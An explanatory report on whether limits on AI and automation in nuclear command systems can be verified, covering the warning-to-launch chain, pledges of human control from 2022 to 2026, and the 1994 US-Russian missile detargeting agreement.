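# Verifying limits on AI and automation in nuclear command systems

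## Nuclear command systems and what verifying a limit on them means

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state learns that it is under attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. These systems have used software since the 1950s. As machine learning has improved, several nuclear-armed governments have promised that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Verifying that promise means finding evidence, if any exists, that could show another government it is being kept, even though the promise covers some of a state's most secret equipment and foreign inspectors cannot examine it.

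The American system is the natural example because the United States has published far more about its arrangements than most nuclear-armed states have about theirs. But the Pentagon still classifies its rules for certifying nuclear command equipment.

### From a warning to a launch

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, works through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared sensors on satellites first detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missile in mid-flight. The system requires warning from independent kinds of sensor so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Software already handles much of this stage. The early-warning radars that the Air Force designed in the 1950s filtered their signals automatically because unaided operators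 could not pick a missile out of cluttered radar returns. By the 1970s, American satellites were using automatic recognition to tell a missile plume from background heat.

Further algorithms then combine the sensor data, and officers assess the result in a series of conferences. In the early ones, they judge whether the warning is sound. A missile attack conference follows if the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and a last conference oversees the sending of orders. In 1979 a training tape set off a false alarm at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, which led to a threat assessment conference but not a missile attack conference. The whole process has to fit into 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and only a few minutes for some missiles fired from submarines. Neighbouring countries have even less time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister claimed that in May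 2025 his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A military with so little time has an obvious reason to want faster machines.

The president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, joins the conference over secure lines. An aide carries the war plans and communications equipment in a briefcase. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses an option that planners either prepared years ago or have adapted to the crisis. Decision support, meaning software that filters, interprets or recommends but leaves the choice to a person, would be used at this stage. Hays suggests that it could simulate how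 an adversary would react to each option. The United States is deliberately ambiguous about whether it would launch on warning or wait for the first detonations. A government that values this ambiguity has a reason to refuse inspection of the conference stage, even if it has no wish to cheat.

The command centre in the Pentagon turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it over several channels at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must each confirm the order and act on it, and no single person has all the information the procedure needs. Most American weapons also carry a coded electronic lock. Machines encrypt and carry the order, while people authenticate it and turn the keys. The command system is still needed after launch, and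 Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, counts lasting control over the surviving forces among its basic tasks.

### The five functions, and what the term covers

American official texts divide this work into five functions, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, set out in a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank:

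- Situational awareness, or "situation monitoring" in the official wording: collecting and assessing information about forces and events.
- Planning: writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Decision making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute, stop or disable, and preventing unauthorised use.
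- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

The same five functions appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5119.01C* (2007), alongside the systems that distribute emergency action messages, so the list is fairly settled. However, the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review also lists five functions but divides them differently, with attack detection as one and presidential conferencing as another. The difference is minor for most purposes, but it creates a loophole in a rule that forbids something "in decision making," because an attack-assessment program might count as decision making under one list but not the other.

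The gap is wider between countries. Su and colleagues report that NC3 in China refers primarily to the software and applications used in technical command and control systems, whereas the American definition covers a set of infrastructures. Two governments could sign the same sentence about AI in NC3, and one might take the term to mean software while the other also included satellites, aircraft, procedures and crews.

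Cortino and Murphy put the American system at over 250 components, which successive programmes added over decades without one overall design. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that many conventional sensors and networks feed into the nuclear system or could do so, and that official descriptions leave them out. To verify a limit, an inspector would first need an agreed boundary for the system, and at present even the United States would struggle to draw one.

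### Fixed rules and machine learning

Most of the automation in the chain above follows fixed rules. An engineer writes down a condition (if a heat source is brighter than a set value and moves like a rising missile, raise an alert), and anyone who has the code can read it and work out what the program will do. In machine learning, engineers instead give a program many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The result may distinguish real launches from reflected sunlight better than a handwritten rule, but the reason for any one answer is spread across those numbers, and people cannot simply read it there. Su and colleagues call this the "black box" problem. They add that there have been very few nuclear crises, so a model has little real data from which to learn what one looks like. An adversary might also corrupt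 that data.

None of this makes the older kind of automation safe. In 1983 Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system, malfunctioned and warned of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false.

The distinction matters when drafting a limit because the most dangerous device needs no machine learning. A few if-then rules wired to a transmitter would be enough to launch weapons without a human decision, and a ban on "AI in launch decisions" might not cover them. By contrast, a learned model that predicts when a radar needs a new part would fall clearly within force management and worry few people. A workable limit therefore has to specify both the technique and where in the chain it is used.

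It is hard to establish from outside how much machine learning the chain already contains. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Six months earlier, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decision-making, and he spoke of adopting them into the "nuclear systems architecture". The two statements are consistent only if the uses Cotton described do not count as putting AI "directly" into those systems or procedures.

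### Four kinds of limit

The rule that "a human decides" is too vague to verify. As Su and colleagues point out, states have not yet fully specified which actions must remain under human control. A limit that another government could test would need to be narrower. The four main candidates are no automated launch path, no machine learning in named functions, separation of launch systems from analytical networks, and limits on the influence of decision support. Only the ban on automated launch paths and the separation of networks would, in principle, leave much physical evidence.

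An automated launch path is any route from sensor data to a launch order that needs no human decision at that moment. This definition excludes some arrangements that might look automatic, such as the letters British prime ministers write telling submarine captains what to do if all communication is lost. The political decision is made long before the event, but a captain must still conclude that the time has come, and a crew must still act. A less clear case is the rocket the United States developed in 1961 to broadcast launch codes if leaders could not get orders out by other means. Whether a device like that would breach the ban depends on who decides to fire the rocket. An automated path needs a connection from a computer to the launch equipment and some mechanism to replace the crew's manual actions. An inspector with access to a launch centre could look for both, but proving that no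 such path exists anywhere in the system is much harder.

A ban on machine learning in named functions, such as attack assessment, would directly address the black-box worry, but violations would be nearly invisible. A trained model is a file of numbers, and it can run on a computer that looks like any other. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously hopeful about verifying rules on AI, but only for the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, which is much easier for inspectors to detect. A program that classifies radar returns would not need hardware on that scale.

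Separation would keep launch systems on one network and analytical software on another, with no electronic link between them. Cables, gateways and antennas are physical objects, so two states could at least discuss how to show each other that a particular site has no such connection. In practice, nuclear communications are not kept this separate. According to Hays, the satellites that the United States certified to carry nuclear orders spend most of their time on conventional military traffic, and Cortino and Murphy describe a move towards internet-like networks for nuclear communications. Separation would also not stop people from passing on AI-derived conclusions by word of mouth. An analyst may rely on an AI summary and then brief a general, who briefs the president, and Shanahan warns that the people at the end of that chain may not know that AI shaped what they heard.

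The remaining limits concern the machine's influence on human decisions. A state could bar its software from recommending a strike option, or require officers to record their own assessment before they see the machine's. Shanahan proposes that American leaders demand explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. These rules address the central problem, since a person who trusts the machine too readily (automation bias) can approve every step while exercising very little judgement. But a breach would consist of a screen layout, a training habit or a few seconds of deference under stress, none of which would be visible in satellite images.

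### What verification consists of

Verifying a commitment means gathering evidence about whether a party keeps it, and then judging that evidence. In nuclear arms control, this has usually had three parts. First, a state declares what it has and where. Others then monitor the state to check whether the declaration is accurate and complete. Finally, governments judge whether the findings amount to a violation. This judgement is political as well as technical, because governments must also decide how to respond.

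Monitoring relies heavily on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and signals intelligence, used without needing another state's consent. Under some of their agreements, Washington and Moscow used little else. Under others, they also reported the numbers, types and locations of their limited weapons and let inspectors visit, mostly to take fairly simple measurements. Inspectors can see under a roof, which satellites cannot, but they need the host's consent and normally follow rules about where they may go. Together, these methods work well for missiles and silos, which are large and hard to move. Neither method shows which program is running on a computer in a bunker, and even an inspector who reached the computer would face another problem, because a copy of the software may not be the version in use.

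No monitoring system catches every violation, and governments usually require only that it detect a militarily significant one in time to respond. This standard is easier to meet for missiles. One hidden missile changes little when each side has hundreds, and a hidden force big enough to matter takes years to build, so the other side has many chances to notice. The standard is harder to meet for command software, because a single automated launch path could be significant and an operator might be able to switch it on in the middle of a crisis, when there is no time left to respond. Inspectors would therefore have to look for preparations, such as an extra link, a receiver or a test.

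Monitoring can fail by missing a real violation or by raising a false alarm about an innocent state, and efforts to reduce one error often increase the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a method flags 90 per cent of the systems that contain a forbidden link and 10 per cent of those that do not. If 50 of 1,000 systems contain such a link, the method flags 45 of them and misses 5, but it also wrongly flags 95 others, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. When violations are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, and a false accusation between nuclear powers does harm of its own.

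The historical record is better than one might expect from those figures. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification systems for non-proliferation, US-Russian arms limits and nuclear testing. Each had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, though undiscovered violations would not be in the record. Weaker systems did fail. An earlier inspection regime for civilian nuclear material concentrated on the sites that states had declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and let Iraq come close to a bomb. A command system poses the same problem, but it is harder to solve, because the state could show visitors a genuine launch centre, with its crews and keys, and keep the automatic route somewhere else.

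### Treaties, political commitments and the candidate methods

A treaty binds its parties under international law. A political commitment is a public promise between states that is not legally binding, though a government that abandons one damages its reputation and faces whatever the other side does in response. Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework obliges nuclear-armed states to keep a "human in the loop", that is, to require a person's approval before an action can proceed. Shanahan thinks formal agreements against giving AI launch authority are unlikely in the near term.

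Legal force and verification are separate matters, although people often run them together. The United States and Russia concluded a binding treaty in 2002, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, that had no inspection system of its own. European states, for their part, agreed to inspect one another's conventional forces under the Vienna Document, which is only a political commitment. So the lack of a treaty on AI in nuclear command does not by itself rule out checking. The candidate methods are these, starting with the most technical:

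- A state could keep tamper-evident records of human authorisations, in which any later alteration or deletion would show.
- Two states could adopt cooperative technical measures, such as an agreed device that examines a secret object and displays only "pass" or "fail".
- Each side could rely on intelligence, including its national technical means, to look for signs of a forbidden system without the other's help.
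- A state could demonstrate to inspectors that it has removed or disabled a particular component.
- It could disclose its architecture, stating which parts the command system has, how they connect and where people must act.
- It could simply declare that humans will decide, which costs least and is what nuclear-armed governments have so far been most willing to do.

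## Pledges of human control, 2022 to 2026

By late 2026, six of the nine nuclear-armed states had issued or endorsed some version of a pledge that humans will decide on nuclear use. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the pledge in 2022. In 2024, Pakistan endorsed the blueprint of a Seoul summit on military AI, which includes a line on human control over nuclear decisions. China followed in November 2024 and Russia in May 2026. In an October 2025 survey of the field, Su and colleagues found no clear official position from India, Israel or North Korea.

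| Date and parties | The promise | Part of the command chain | Data, inspection or consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: US, UK, France | Human control and involvement in critical actions | From warning to the carrying out of orders | None attached to the promise |
| November 2024: US, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The decision | None |
| December 2025: UN General Assembly | States should affirm human control and oversight, and rule out autonomous decisions | Any nuclear command system that includes AI | States should publish their policies |
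| May 2026: Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role | Unspecified | None |
| 19 November 2026: US, China (American account) | Humans take part in military decisions that involve AI | Military action in general | None announced |
| 19 November 2026: China, Russia, US | Nuclear war must never be fought | None; no mention of AI | A dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date |

### From the 2022 working paper to the UN resolution

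The 2022 pledge covers more of the chain from warning to launch than any of the others. In a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) presents this text alongside later pledges. The wording covers the sensors and analysts that inform a decision as well as the orders and crews that carry it out.

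The American version has since become shorter. In its 2022 policy review, the Pentagon promised a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, which Kimball also quotes, the United States promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" those decisions, omitting "all actions critical to". On a strict reading, the new wording requires a person somewhere in the process rather than at every critical step, though the change may be only editorial. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they analyse its vast data streams. If any of that analysis informs nuclear decisions, the pledge holds only if having a person read and judge the software's output counts as keeping a human in the loop.

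Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed the point, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. China had never made this statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024). The statement covers only the decision itself, so software that classifies a radar track, ranks strike options or relays the order would fall outside it, unless "decision" also includes the assessment and consultation that American doctrine places under decision making. The two governments had little chance to settle which meaning they intended. Their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva that May, had reportedly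 not touched on nuclear decisions, and their nuclear talks had stalled.

In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to "adopt and publish national policies and doctrines" on AI in nuclear command, according to the clause Kimball quotes. Those policies should affirm that command systems that include AI remain "subject to human control and oversight" and will "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also put this principle into operation, a provision missing from the other texts. The resolution is only a recommendation, and a published doctrine would be another declaration, but other governments could compare it with budgets, exercises and intelligence.

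The clause applies to systems that integrate AI, so it might not cover an automated launch path built from fixed rules. It also refers to "nuclear-weapon states", which in NPT usage means the five states the treaty recognises and would leave out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

In its own report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia declared that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and called this approach "an immutable constant". Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands the country's land-based missile forces, was less categorical in a December 2024 interview. He said that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical" because the military had not yet fully studied the technology. Su and colleagues, who cite that interview, also report that Russia rejected any discussion of the "forms and degrees of human involvement"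 in the UN debate on autonomous conventional weapons. Another government would want to know precisely those details. Neither Russia's report nor China's part in the Lima statement offers a way to check the promise.

### The Shenzhen meetings of November 2026

The most recent understanding is also the most poorly documented. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the American account of their agreement comes from a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI), according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation"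 should begin without a human being involved.

These formulations are not equivalent. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, while "major military actions" might not. Taken literally, the first also has the machine making the decision and a person taking part, whereas the Lima text put the person in control. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, so it would be unwise to read much into his grammar, but no better text is available. He did not name nuclear weapons, but a nuclear launch is a major military action on any sensible definition, so the understanding presumably covers it, along with much else.

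The Chinese account is different. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026). This sentence doesn't mention military decisions, and it records a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement. The fuller Chinese summary in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds a call for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks, but no rule for armed forces. Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House two months earlier, when he spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control" (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). It seems to be his usual position on AI in general. He may well have accepted a military rule in private, but the Chinese summary does not commit him to one.

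No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on the technology. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's report for a Hong Kong outlet, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

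On the same day, Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin in a written three-way declaration. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) lists its four points: reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and a reaffirmation that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The fourth point also includes a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, and the leaders gave no date for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Washington, Beijing and Moscow had each already affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in some form, so a joint sentence on it should have been easy to write. The reason they left it out is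 not public.

The closest thing to a provision for consultation dates from September 2026. Bessent announced a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and said that Washington had proposed a notification mechanism. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on a channel for AI safety. A government worried about the other's command system could in principle raise its concerns there. But both announcements concerned AI in general, and Trump had posted before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the value of any hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

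### What "human control" leaves open

All of these promises use terms that governments have not defined for nuclear command. Su and colleagues report that a state might equate human control with a human in the loop, a human "on the loop" (a person who supervises and can interrupt an action that otherwise goes ahead), or something else. A state whose system sends a launch order unless an officer cancels it within two minutes could plausibly affirm "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". So could a state whose officers study the raw sensor data and use no AI at all. The same words would then cover very different levels of autonomy, and each government might sincerely believe that the other had made the same promise it had.

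Diplomats have argued over a similar phrase for conventional weapons since 2014. A 2024 UN report lists what states think a human operator must be able to do: exercise judgement, limit a weapon's tasks, targets, area and duration, change its mission, and interrupt or switch it off. Such a list is far easier to test than the word "control", but states still disagree about how to apply it. Britain holds that the human role will vary with the weapon and setting, while the United States largely avoids "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The list also only partly suits nuclear forces, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so human control depends almost entirely on what people do before launch.

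"In the loop" once meant something more demanding than it often does now. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase has historically meant a person who would "verify and analyze the information" from the command system, deal with its technical faults, and make the launch decision. That would cover the work of a duty officer such as Petrov as well as a president's. A state could automate the officer's job, keep the president's, and still satisfy the narrow reading of the Lima text, but it would lose the kind of check that worked in 1983.

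### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth making

Supporters of these pledges argue that a public promise creates an expectation that governments can build on, though they do not claim that anyone can verify it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the Lima statement an important first step, and a policy paper from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025) describes the emphasis on human control as a "modest but significant entry point" to wider arms control. If a leak revealed an automatic launch system, the discovery would be alarming even without a pledge, but a pledge would let other governments call it a broken commitment. Su and colleagues think that the five NPT nuclear powers already treat human control as an implicit norm, though those states have made no formal joint declaration.

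The spread of the wording is some evidence for this view. Three Western allies used it first, and within four years Pakistan, China, the General Assembly and Russia had used it too. But other texts have left it out. A 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained the nuclear sentence, and the published version does not. The Shenzhen declaration also omits it, though it would have fit naturally there. If this is a norm, states seem willing to affirm it when doing so requires nothing of them and to drop it when it would complicate another text.

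The 2023 deletion came about partly because non-nuclear states objected. In closed meetings, their officials argued that a rule about who may decide on nuclear use could legitimise the decision itself, so long as a human makes it. The 2022 phrase "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" does make such decisions sound like an ordinary function of government. A clause stating that the pledge implies no right to use nuclear weapons would address much of this objection, and nuclear-armed states would lose little by accepting it.

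Sceptics argue that the pledges forbid something no leader wants to do anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than others to delegate consequential decisions to people or machines. In China, it notes, the authority to launch rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party. This is a good argument against the idea that a ruler would willingly give a machine the launch codes. It also makes the pledges more credible, since a promise that matches a leader's own interest is easier to believe without inspection.

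The argument has two weaknesses, however. First, interests differ between states and can change. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former arms control officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, lists among its topics why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Karakaev's "currently" also allows for a different answer once the technology improves. Second, leaders can lose control without choosing to give it up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

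A harsher criticism is that such promises constrain only the governments that keep them, which may give up something useful while others sign and cheat. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, observe that there would be no simple way to verify the commitments even if every nuclear state made them. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, includes the difficulty of verification in his five principles for using AI in the nuclear enterprise, along with meaningful human control.

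How much the lack of verification matters depends on what the honest state gives up. A country that obeys a missile limit while its rival secretly builds more missiles ends up weaker. It loses much less by forgoing an automated launch path, because it keeps its weapons and its ability to retaliate. A rival that secretly built such a system would increase the risk of accidental war for both countries without obviously gaining anything. The lack of verification is therefore a less serious problem for the launch path than for decision support, where faster analysis may bring a real military advantage and a restrained state could fall behind. Governments have restrained themselves without verification before, most notably in the nuclear withdrawals of 1991. Honest governments can also make commitments at home. In 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI must not compromise "the principle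 of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Foreign governments cannot enforce that policy, but congressional committees can question officials about it and withhold money.

The last group of critics accept the principle and want governments to turn it into procedures. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that set operational safeguards. Kimball would keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, bar AI from choosing targets, and have nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems. Disconnecting the algorithms would leave some physical evidence, and the reports would at least make governments explain what they mean by the principle.

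Saltini and Pan would go further and replace "human in the loop" as the main test. They borrow from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986, American regulators set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and they later gave operators more freedom in how to meet safety goals. The counterpart for command systems might be a ceiling on the risk of accidental launch, such as one in ten million per year. Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails.

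Suppose, with invented figures, that warning software produces convincing but false threat data once in twenty years. The chance that other sensors fail to correct it is one in a hundred, as is the chance that officers miss it and the chance that a leader acts on the resulting advice. If each figure already allows for the failures before it, the annual risk is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in twenty million, which is below the ceiling. If the officers have grown used to trusting the software and miss the error one time in ten, the risk rises to one in two million, five times the ceiling. A human is in the loop in both cases, which is why Saltini and Pan think the pledge alone provides "little more than an illusion of safety".

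This argument is strong on safety but weak on verification, because a rival government would have to trust a state's own estimates of how its secret equipment and officers fail. Those estimates are harder to check than whether a cable exists, and there have been too few nuclear crises to calibrate them. Saltini and Pan concede that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would expose how little the existing pledges guarantee. The proposal has a lot to recommend it as a discipline that each state applies to itself, but a numerical ceiling promised to a rival would require even more trust than the pledge it replaced.

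## The 1994 missile detargeting agreement and why software resists inspection

Nuclear powers had made promises about the contents of their launch computers before the pledges of human control. In Moscow on 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries. *Mutual Detargeting*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, includes the text of their declaration, which set a deadline of 30 May, after which the missiles "will not be targeted". Keeping the promise required only a change of data. The agreement left every missile and warhead where it was, and neither government could tell whether the other had made the change.

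### What changed in the computers

A ballistic missile needs its aim point before launch because its guidance computer steers early in the flight and the warheads then coast to their targets. The military detargets a missile by changing the target data stored in that computer. The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994) describes the American method. Newer missiles, such as the land-based Peacekeeper and the submarine-launched D-5, would hold no targets. The guidance computer of the older Minuteman III always needed a target, so the military would give it one in the open ocean.

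Accounts of Russia's detargeting differ. Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official at the Russian foreign ministry, wrote soon after the summit that Russia would withdraw the flight programs from all its strategic missiles (*Nukes Without Targets*, The Moscow Times). Blair, a former US Air Force officer who studied Russian command systems at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997) that he had concluded otherwise. He believed the Russian military had merely switched its missiles to a "zero flight plan" and left several wartime targets in each missile's memory.

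The difference matters most in an accidental launch. By Kozin's account, a missile launched by mistake would have no target, while by Blair's it would switch automatically to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. Blair accepted that an accidental American launch would end in the ocean. Clinton's officials claimed much more. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, said in 1996 that Russian detargeting had "eliminated the risk to us of an accidental launch".

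The two accounts also bear on whether Russia kept its word. FAS's *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* describes the agreement as a pledge not to store the other country's coordinates in the missiles. On that reading, Russia would have broken its promise by leaving the targets in memory. But the declaration says only that the missiles will not be targeted, and a Russian officer could fairly argue that a missile on a zero flight plan is not targeted. Under either reading, Americans could not check whether Russia had complied, because they could not read the electronic memory.

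People also disagreed about how quickly the old targets could be restored. The White House official said it would take minutes rather than seconds, and General Igor Sergeyev, who became Russia's defence minister in 1997, gave a similar estimate for most missiles. Blair put it at ten seconds. He said the General Staff could re-aim all its silo-based missiles from Moscow over a computer network called Signal-A, and that American forces could re-aim theirs just as fast. He gave Congress no source beyond his own research, but he described a mechanism, and officials in both capitals had a reason to prefer the longer figure. Russian procedures allowed about 15 minutes in total for detecting an attack, deciding and launching, so retargeting that took a few minutes would have used up much of that time, while a ten-second delay would have made no difference.

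### A promise without inspectors

When a reporter asked whether teams from each country would watch the change, the White House official said there would be no verification measures. Asked whether the Russians had objected to verification, he said the issue "didn't really come up". He found it astonishing that, so soon after the Cold War, American and Russian officers had described to each other in detail how they would detarget their missiles. Those descriptions disclosed real information, but they could not show that anyone had followed the procedure. Sergeyev told CBS that the two countries were acting "on total confidence to one another". Other governments copied the idea anyway. Britain detargeted its missiles on its own initiative, and China and Russia exchanged a similar promise in 1994, according to FAS.

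Clinton presented the promise as a fact despite the lack of evidence. By February 1997 he had said at least 130 times that Russian missiles no longer targeted Americans, often adding that none pointed at American children. The count appears in the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), the record of a floor debate that June. Curt Weldon, a congressman from Pennsylvania, thought the claim was weakening public support for missile defence. Weldon (1997), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*, had already quoted a letter in which the defence secretary admitted that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". He now wanted the president to certify whether the United States could verify Russian targeting, how long retargeting would take, and whether a missile would retarget itself in an accidental launch.

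Ronald Dellums, who spoke against the amendment, shared the concern but thought nobody could meet the certification requirement. He preferred a report and more work on making such promises verifiable. Weldon's complaint was still fair, and it also applies to the newer pledges. A president today could just as easily tell voters that no foreign machine can start a nuclear war, with no better evidence.

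### Why a visit to the silo would not have helped

If Russia had invited American officers to inspect a missile in June 1994, the missile would have looked the same whether its memory held the coordinates of Chicago or no target at all. Loading a target changes the electrical state of some memory cells without changing the size, weight or radiation that an inspector could measure from outside.

If the officers had asked to see the contents of the memory on a screen, the host's software would have controlled the display, and a few extra lines of code could have made it show zeros. A copy of the program might not match the one in use. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can show that two files are identical, but the inspectors would still have to know that the hash came from the memory the missile would use at launch.

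An inspector who is satisfied with a program's source code, which programmers write and people can read, must still check that the machine runs that program. A compiler turns source code into the instructions the machine runs, so the inspector has to rebuild the program and compare the result with what is on the machine. Two honest copies may differ because they came from different versions of the compiler, and a doctored compiler can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source. For detargeting, even a perfect match would have proved little, because the military loads targets separately as data, and a missile aimed at Chicago can run exactly the same code as one aimed at nothing.

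Missile targets could have been restored within ten seconds of inspectors leaving. An inspection gives useful warning only if undoing the measure takes longer than the gap between checks. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, compared detargeting with physical steps that meet this condition much better. Maintenance crews could pin open the switch that lets a missile's engine ignite, and would then have to enter each silo to remove the pin by hand. If warheads were removed from missiles, putting them back would take weeks. Satellites would detect the work, and inspectors could use visits already allowed under START, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, to confirm that the warheads were missing. To get the same assurance about target data, an inspector would have to watch the computer continuously.

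Technical devices might take over some of that watching. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that would show, over an encrypted satellite link, that nobody had put a removed component back. Kozin proposed something similar for detargeting, an unforgeable tag on each missile's computer system, though he admitted that it would hardly work on a submerged submarine. A seal works well for a missing part because someone has to break it to put the part back, but it works less well for data because crews load targets through the computer's ordinary connections and could leave the tag untouched. A tag that also monitored the data would have to read the targets, and by reading enough of them the other side would learn the war plan.

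Even a perfect inspection of one silo would not cover the rest of the system. Blair described two ways the Russian General Staff could launch its missiles. It could send launch codes to the crews, or it could bypass them and fire the land-based missiles by remote control from war rooms near Moscow. Visitors who watched a crew rehearse would have learned nothing about the remote route. People give the order in both cases, though Blair also mentioned Perimetr, a back-up system for quasi-automatic retaliation.

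### What neutrons revealed about the SS-20

Arms control inspectors had recently solved a problem that looks similar. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* reports that American negotiators argued an SS-25 launch canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Nuclear warheads emit fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

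After considerable discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons. An American team took benchmark readings during a special inspection in the summer of 1989, and inspectors compared later measurements with them. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the treaty's only verification provision that involved the nuclear parts of the weapons. According to Sandia Lab News, Sandia designed the equipment, and inspectors later used it under START and New START to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear really were.

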